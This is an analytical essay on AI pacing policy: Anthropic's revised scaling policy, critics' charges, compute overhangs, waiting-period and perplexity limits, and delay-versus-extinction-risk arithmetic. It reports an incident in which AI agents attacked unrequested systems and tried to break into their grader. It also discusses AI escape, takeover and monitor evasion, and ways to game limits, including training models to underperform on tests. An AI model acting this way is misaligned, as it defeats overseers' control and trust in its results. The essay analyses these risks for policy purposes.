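Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

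Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
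- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would lead governments to act, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards it couldn't build alone.** The research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest level of security against theft by hostile states was not yet possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

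Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

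Anthropic's new policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no firm promise for a close race against careless rivals, the case it says it expects, and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

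Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its restraint, so it has to consider that they may also follow it in backing away from such commitments. In July 2026, Axios described a wider move away from these pledges in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

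### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and then racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

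The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI, Guillaume Verdon of e/acc and Irving, who had taken the case for scaling to DeepMind, also signed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good.

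Verdon wants AI to go faster, so he can't have signed the statement to complain about speed. He and Soares can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading and that the company wants too much power without agreeing on whether it should slow down. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one. It does not estimate how much Anthropic has sped anything up. A few signers also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

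The accusation about lobbying has some basis. In 2024 Anthropic opposed the first version of California's SB 1047 and asked legislators to remove a provision that would let the state sue developers before any harm had occurred. It gave the bill cautious support after they amended it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked well enough to write them into law. Critics replied that AI companies could start from the methods other industries had used to manage risk for decades.

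Ten days after the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to that vision. This defends the company's purpose but doesn't address the charge that it is racing to build what it warns about.

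Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports him saying they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

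### What difference Anthropic has made

Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 two years later, according to Fortune. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000. Many of its researchers would have worked on frontier models anyway, as its founders had done at OpenAI.

If Anthropic employs a fifth of all frontier researchers, and half of them would otherwise have worked for its rivals, the field would have 10% fewer researchers without Anthropic. With crowding at *λ* = 0.3, research would be about 3% slower, a loss of 11 days a year. If three-quarters would have joined rivals, the loss would be between five and six days a year. These shares are guesses, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic's researchers are average. If METR is right that Anthropic has recently doubled its own pace, its contribution in 2026 could be considerably larger.

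Anthropic's effect on investment is harder to trace. Some of its defenders suggested in 2024 that it had drawn investment away from more dangerous companies. Others doubted that OpenAI had found it harder to raise funds. One defender then guessed that, without Anthropic, venture capitalists would have backed another start-up less interested in safety, and Google would have spent the money it invested in Anthropic on its own models. If so, Anthropic changed who received the money more than it changed the total, at least until its own revenue grew large enough to pay for chips.

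Another approach is to estimate how long other companies would have taken to reach the same frontier if Anthropic's models had never existed. In early 2024 they would have needed almost no extra time, because GPT-4 was about as good as Claude 3. In November 2026 OpenAI would probably have needed weeks or a few months to match Claude Fable 5.2, since it released the second-ranked model within about a week of Fable 5.2.

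Both estimates cover only Anthropic's direct contribution and leave out competition, which is what critics usually mean by a race. OpenAI may train larger models, or test them for less time, because Anthropic is close behind or ahead. The commenter who reported Anthropic's wish to stay just behind the frontier also complained that the two companies were already pushing each other forward in 2023. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether companies shorten their safety testing when a rival is about to release a model.

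Anthropic claims several gains for safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted scaling policies within months of Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's policy also pushed it to build filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and some other companies have since built similar ones. Others deserve some of the credit. Before a summit in November 2023, for example, the British government asked the leading companies to describe their scaling policies, although Anthropic had lobbied for such policies in Britain.

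Both sides tend to apply the counterfactual test to only half of the question, either speed or safety. Anthropic's supporters often say that someone else would have built the models anyway, but credit the company with safety measures that someone else might also have adopted. Ellen credits Amodei's group with speeding up AI by years, but says any company in its place would have trained its models to avoid the same obvious harms.

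When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he counted the company's part in speeding up AI and worsening the race as real harms. He weighed them against things that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as showing others how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He concluded that Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he said he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He was about to take a job there, but he said his decision didn't depend on this conclusion.

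His comparison takes the existence of the other companies as given, but some of them were founded for similar reasons. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence a year later. The founders could each reasonably say that the race would continue without them. But Anthropic now cites its rivals as its reason for not pausing, and those rivals include OpenAI, whose early lead Anthropic's founders helped to build.

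## Whether slowing down works, and whether lost time is made up later

Frontier companies could all agree to slow down and still gain little time. If chips and ideas accumulate during the slowdown, the companies can use them as soon as the agreement ends and recover much of the delay. Opponents of a slowdown use this overhang argument to claim that progress would be more sudden later, and some safety researchers have used it to defend work that speeds AI up now.

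### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments ban everyone for one year from training a model stronger than today's best. Chipmakers keep delivering chips, because people still want to use the existing models. Researchers keep finding better training methods in small experiments. When the ban ends, a company can train a much stronger model than it could have at the start, and skip the intermediate models it would otherwise have built.

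How much of the year the company recovers depends on what continued during the pause. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales, and algorithms improve sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If the inputs that continue during the pause multiply effective compute by *g*, the share of the year that the company recovers is

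ln(*g*)/ln(15).

| What continues during a one-year pause | Growth in effective compute by the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 months |
| Chip deliveries | 2.5-fold | About 8 months |
| Research on algorithms | 6-fold | About 4 months |
| Both | 15-fold | Almost none |

The last row understates how much time a pause gains. The company still needs weeks or months to train its new model. AI systems also do part of the research now, so a ban on stronger models would slow the search for better algorithms. But the table shows why banning only large training runs gains much less time than the ban lasts.

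A jump also gives people less warning. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Shah giving this kind of reason for doubting that anyone should actively slow AI down. He thought a growing stock of compute and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. With more chips available, for example, an AI that escaped control could run more copies of itself.

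Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang. They work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants it to slow down. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. Progress may not jump if governments keep the limit in place or raise it in small steps.

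In 2023, Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because companies would still need time to build chip factories, train staff and develop products. By the same reasoning, delaying AI's visible progress by a year would delay powerful AI by about six months. Christiano also thought that time close to the arrival of dangerous AI was more valuable, because people would take the risks seriously and have better models to study. If a year in that period is worth twice as much as an earlier year, regaining half a year then would make up for losing a full year earlier.

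There is little evidence for this pattern. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, replied to Christiano with preliminary, unpublished findings on AI and other technologies. In that data, a large advance had no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If AI behaves the same way, a one-year gain or delay would be permanent.

### When using up an overhang early helps

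If overhangs are dangerous, someone might want to use them up as they appear. One of Shah's critics in the same discussion set out two conditions under which this is clearly good. First, it must be almost certain that someone will use up the overhang eventually. Second, using it up early must not speed up anything that comes later, for example by attracting investment sooner or giving researchers longer to learn from better systems.

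The critic illustrated the conditions with two imaginary worlds. In one, using up an overhang is the only step left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), so doing so produces AGI at once. In the other, AGI will arrive on a fixed date, say in ten years, and pressing a button produces five years of progress immediately, followed by five years with none. Pressing it doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, and it gives people five years to study much stronger models.

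Spare chips easily meet the first condition, because owners lose money on idle chips. They mostly fail the second, because a company that uses them to train a larger model today can sell that model, spend the revenue on more chips and use the model in its research. If chip factories are already at full capacity, the company can't buy many extra chips with the revenue, but it can still use the model for research.

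Undiscovered uses of a model often meet the first condition too. Christiano pointed out that a trick like chain-of-thought prompting doesn't need a factory or years of training, so researchers who have missed it can catch up quickly. But companies then began to train models to write out their reasoning, and the reasoning models of 2024 took the idea much further. They appeared at about the time Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast. Popularising chain-of-thought a year earlier might have brought some of this later progress forward as well.

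Public surprise comes from a gap between what models can do and what people believe they can do. Some product or accident will almost certainly close the gap, but the timing matters because people change their plans when it closes. ChatGPT made Google and Microsoft hurry, and investors followed. If it had come out earlier, that investment would probably have come earlier too. The open letters and the first AI laws might also have come earlier, so it's harder to tell whether an early surprise is bad than whether it speeds up AI development.

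None of the three kinds of overhang clearly passes the test. Shah thought the test was too strict because he had never claimed that faster progress was good overall, only that smaller overhangs offset part of the harm. The critic then made a weaker claim, that the benefit of using up an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm of having less time. When Shah asked why, the critic pointed to the money and prestige that tempt researchers to think otherwise. Those incentives are a reason to be suspicious of Shah's argument, but they aren't evidence of how large the benefit is.

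The failures also matter for slowdowns. If using spare chips or new tricks early speeds up later progress, leaving them unused must slow it. So part of the delay from a slowdown should last, even though companies make up the rest.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2026

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose one if companies wouldn't agree. No frontier company paused, and no government imposed a pause. Musk, who had signed the letter, started xAI the same year. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. He compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

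*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. Its signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Some added conditions. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the US government gets involved.

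In his September essay, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

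Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with their regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some forms of the second would need government support because they are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

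*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a US law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or release.

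Testing and evaluation slow research only a little by themselves. They are mainly meant to help the government decide when to block something and to catch companies that break the rules. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the part of the law that would slow every company directly. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

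Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

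### How much time a wait gains

During a wait, research continues with the previous model, so a company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days, as long as the company couldn't have finished the next model within the wait. At *s* = 1.5, it loses a third of the wait. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 28 days for a 14-day wait and 120 days for a 60-day wait. The speed-up and the number of generations are invented, but more detailed models give similar answers.

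Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. ASI means artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, 14-day waits delayed ASI by 37 days. Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because the best AI already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

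The AI Futures Project's own forecasts are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With 14-day waits, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer waits assume that they start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The two forecasts also come from the same model, so they are weaker support than two independent forecasts would be.

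Putting off pretraining for six weeks has even less effect in Lifland's model. It delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers keep working during those weeks and have better methods when pretraining starts. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right that six weeks matters a lot to Anthropic's competitive position, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

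In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Waits of 60 to 90 days provide a few months of that. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the government's power to block training, and nobody can forecast how often a government would use it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He assumes that the world is six more generations of Claude away from losing control, and that nothing useful happens during each wait. Even then, Anthropic gains only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

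Lifland views the experiment more favourably. He considers the effect of 14 days small but real, and thinks it is useful for a company to practise waiting before a law requires it.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Any limit on capability needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using the loss from pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to act as an assistant. A model assigns a probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), and its perplexity is

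perplexity = e^loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods of building AI only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

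Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models, although this gave competitors more information about OpenAI's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Before 2026, the scores did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, but few of the other models. The philosopher Toby Ord has also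 raised the concern that the recent drop may be partly an artefact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it used a small amount of test data.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks after Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. He supported this with OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

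| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do but not the most.

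oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the other two drawbacks, which concern how companies would respond. They could change their scores by changing how they train a model or format the test. They would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. A model that learns from rewards can find ways of earning them that its developers didn't intend. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time under a limit to develop better training methods, which is how an algorithmic overhang forms.

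Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits that also used other measurements, and had himself named advances outside pretraining as a weakness. They disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about what it can measure.

Kaplan would combine three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, a test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what people fear, but the third is very hard to estimate. Even with staff inside Anthropic, METR got estimates that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a company could argue indefinitely about whether it had passed a limit of 2.

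### How companies could get around the limits

| What the limit restricts | How a company could get around it | What piles up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Make a strong model look bad at predicting text, or rely on reinforcement learning | Better pretraining methods |
| Scores on capability tests | Avoid training on the skills tested, or train the model to underperform | Better training methods and untested abilities |
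| Compute for capabilities research | Relabel it as safety or product work | Chips that the company can switch back |
| Use of a new model for research | Describe the model as a minor update, or its research as safety work | Models that could speed up research as soon as the wait ends |

Larsen and colleagues show how easily a developer could fake a high loss. The developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter "Z". The model would then give every Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler version. To catch one, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

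A company could also raise its loss without meaning to cheat. It might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several pieces of text at once, or to split words differently, and either change can make losses hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss because they expect companies and auditors to improve the rules over time. They worry more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. That AI could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

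The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much compute companies use for capabilities research. That requires someone to decide which research counts, and a company could call almost anything safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss harmful work, and they mostly ignore activities that need little compute. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but then companies couldn't use their remaining chips for safety research or serving customers.

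Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would be a hard case under any such definition because it can count as both safety and capabilities research. Auditors would also need to see how a company divides its compute, the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's work.

Older laws and orders used training compute as the threshold, and companies may not need to evade it. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took fewer operations to train than the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and President Biden's order. Algorithms have improved so much that a company can now build some of the world's best models without reaching that threshold.

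### A pause and a deal with China

Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but much too small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

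Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland expects it to take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. A slowdown that long would last many times longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal is probably necessary.

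Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress meant to do so, including one on chip security.

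This answer works for the waiting periods. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, and waits of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five months of it at most. The answer works less well for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, which is longer than the gap. For a delay that long, the United States would need either a deal or chip controls that widen the gap considerably.

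The American lead might also shrink by less than the length of the slowdown, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. But nobody knows how much this would slow them down, and an overhang could make the lead shrink faster. Larsen and colleagues warn that spies could steal training methods that American companies had discovered but weren't allowed to use. A slowdown that doesn't protect those methods could help China more than the United States.

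The US and China have moved somewhat towards cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline needs far less trust than a limit on training, because neither country has to check what the other is doing in its data centres.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do and without waiting for a deal. He supports a strategy that its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Alexander argues against this strategy in an essay, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defend it.

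If Anthropic stopped alone, it would probably gain little time directly, because OpenAI is close behind and many of Anthropic's researchers might join rivals. The main argument for stopping alone is that it would raise awareness. A leading company that gave up its lead, and perhaps most of its stock market value, might persuade governments in a way that essays can't. But Shah was concerned that efforts to slow AI tend to hold back the most safety-conscious developers more than others.

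### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics of Amodei's plan call it regulatory capture, and some kinds of pacing would protect the leading companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement among rivals to release better products more slowly is hard to distinguish from a cartel, even when their reasons are good.

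A limit on capability would let other companies catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit. A limit on research compute would also restrict the largest companies most if it were the same for everyone, but it would preserve their lead if each company could keep a fixed share of the compute it used before. Whether pacing entrenches the leaders therefore depends on details that the proposals mostly don't specify.

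### An accelerationist case for pacing

Some kinds of delay might bring AI's benefits sooner, although people who want those benefits quickly have an obvious reason to oppose slowing down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying about people who rush, make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

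An accelerationist should accept a short delay if it makes a longer one sufficiently less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident would lead governments to stop frontier development for two years. A rule that delays AI by two months would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than about eight percentage points, since 8% of 24 months is roughly two months. If the accident would instead delay AI by ten years, as nuclear accidents arguably delayed nuclear power, the reduction would only need to exceed about 1.7 percentage points.

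It is hard to know how much a given rule lowers the risk. A 60-day wait could lower it a lot if evaluators use the time to find a dangerous flaw, but hardly at all if the model sits unused. Pachocki's proposal handles this better than a fixed wait because companies can't move on until they reach a safety milestone. But if nobody reaches the milestone, the wait never ends, a drawback that an accelerationist would quickly notice.

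## What delay costs and what it might buy

Suppose a slowdown delays powerful AI by a year. Some people would die during that year whom the technology could have saved if it had turned out well, but safety researchers would have another year to reduce any risk that it kills everyone. Whether speeding up AI is bad depends on which effect is larger, and that depends heavily on whether people who haven't been born yet count.

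### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Astronomical Waste* (2003) with an apparent case for speed. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and that each could support some 10 billion people. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

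But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of what humanity could have had, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million is 1% of a billion.

This reasoning counts the happiness of everyone who could ever exist. Bostrom pointed out that the answer is less clear for someone who cares only about existing people. Such a person wants people alive today to live long enough to enjoy the new technology, and so has to weigh the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe.

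Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument also implies humanity should reduce the risk even if that demands extreme sacrifices from people now alive, so a democratic government couldn't base its policy on that argument.

### Barnett's objections

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argues that Bostrom's reasoning applies to an asteroid strike but not to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that wiped out humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through the universe. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But he thinks the loss would be limited to them, so we should weigh it against the lives AI could save.

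Toby Tremlett replied that AI might not outlive us, because someone could use it to make a biological weapon before AI systems could run their own power stations, and then humans and AI would both die out. Another commenter, Denkenberger, replied that Barnett's argument works only if an AI civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today may only delay the loss of human control, and that the delay would be very short by astronomical standards.

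That answer requires near certainty, as Denkenberger pointed out. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that preventing a takeover keeps humans in control for good, and that a human future would be only 1% more valuable than an AI one. Preventing the takeover is then worth a ten-thousandth of the future's value. A year's delay loses about a billionth of that value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of takeover by a thousandth of a percentage point.

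Barnett's better defence is that nobody can predict effects on the far future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and nobody decides whether to go to war by estimating the effects over a billion years. If we have no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, the expected difference is zero, and the astronomical numbers don't affect the decision. Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett can't call the harms unpredictable and still assume the benefits. Barnett could reply that the next few decades are easier to predict than the far future, though a cure for ageing within decades is also uncertain.

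### The break-even for people alive today

Even if only living people count, Barnett would accept some delays. He thinks a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not.

About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. Assume, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, and it pays if

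(reduction in extinction risk) × 8.2 billion > 60 million.

A one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Neither of Barnett's examples is close to that threshold. His one-year delay saves an expected 820 million lives and loses 60 million, while his ten-year delay saves 82 million and loses 600 million. He puts the ten-year loss at nearly a billion, which is too high at current death rates, but the delay loses more lives than it saves on either figure. A one-year delay that reduced the risk by just one percentage point would still be worthwhile, because it would save an expected 82 million lives and lose 60 million.

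The threshold falls further when the assumptions are less generous to AI or when future people count:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death at once | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents a third of deaths | 0.24 points |
| AI gives each person who would have died 10 more years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.18 points |
| AI prevents every death, but has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.37 points |
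| AI prevents every death, and ten future generations as large as today's population also count | 0.07 points |
| Everyone who could ever live counts, as in *Astronomical Waste* | 0.0000001 points |

The threshold halves at a 50% risk because half of the people who die from a delay would have died from AI anyway. A delay therefore causes fewer additional deaths when AI is more dangerous.

Guthmann also pointed out that new drugs take at least seven years or so to win approval, so he doubts that AI that arrived in 2030 would change medicine much before the early 2040s. This affects the threshold less than one might expect, because if AI arrived a year later, the cures would probably come a year later too, and the delay would still lead to a year of deaths that the cures could have prevented. Slow approval reduces the deaths caused by delay only if something other than AI determines when the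 cures arrive, such as a shortage of hospitals that can run trials.

A year's delay also deprives people of a year of greater wealth and better health, which raises the threshold. If AI would have protected the world from other catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, the threshold should also rise by the yearly risk of extinction from those.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should use it until

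*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10. For the average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

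The result depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, people should stop only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so Americans should never start.

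In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk when they adopt AI, and AI can lengthen their lives. With *γ* at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises that limit to only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. The model therefore supports Barnett's appeal to medicine more strongly than his appeal to prosperity.

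In this model, caring more about the future can justify taking either less risk or more. When Jones gave future generations more weight, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, but rose to 91% if AI halved the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. This assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI. If people could wait and get the same cures later at less risk, they would have no reason to accept a 91% chance of extinction.

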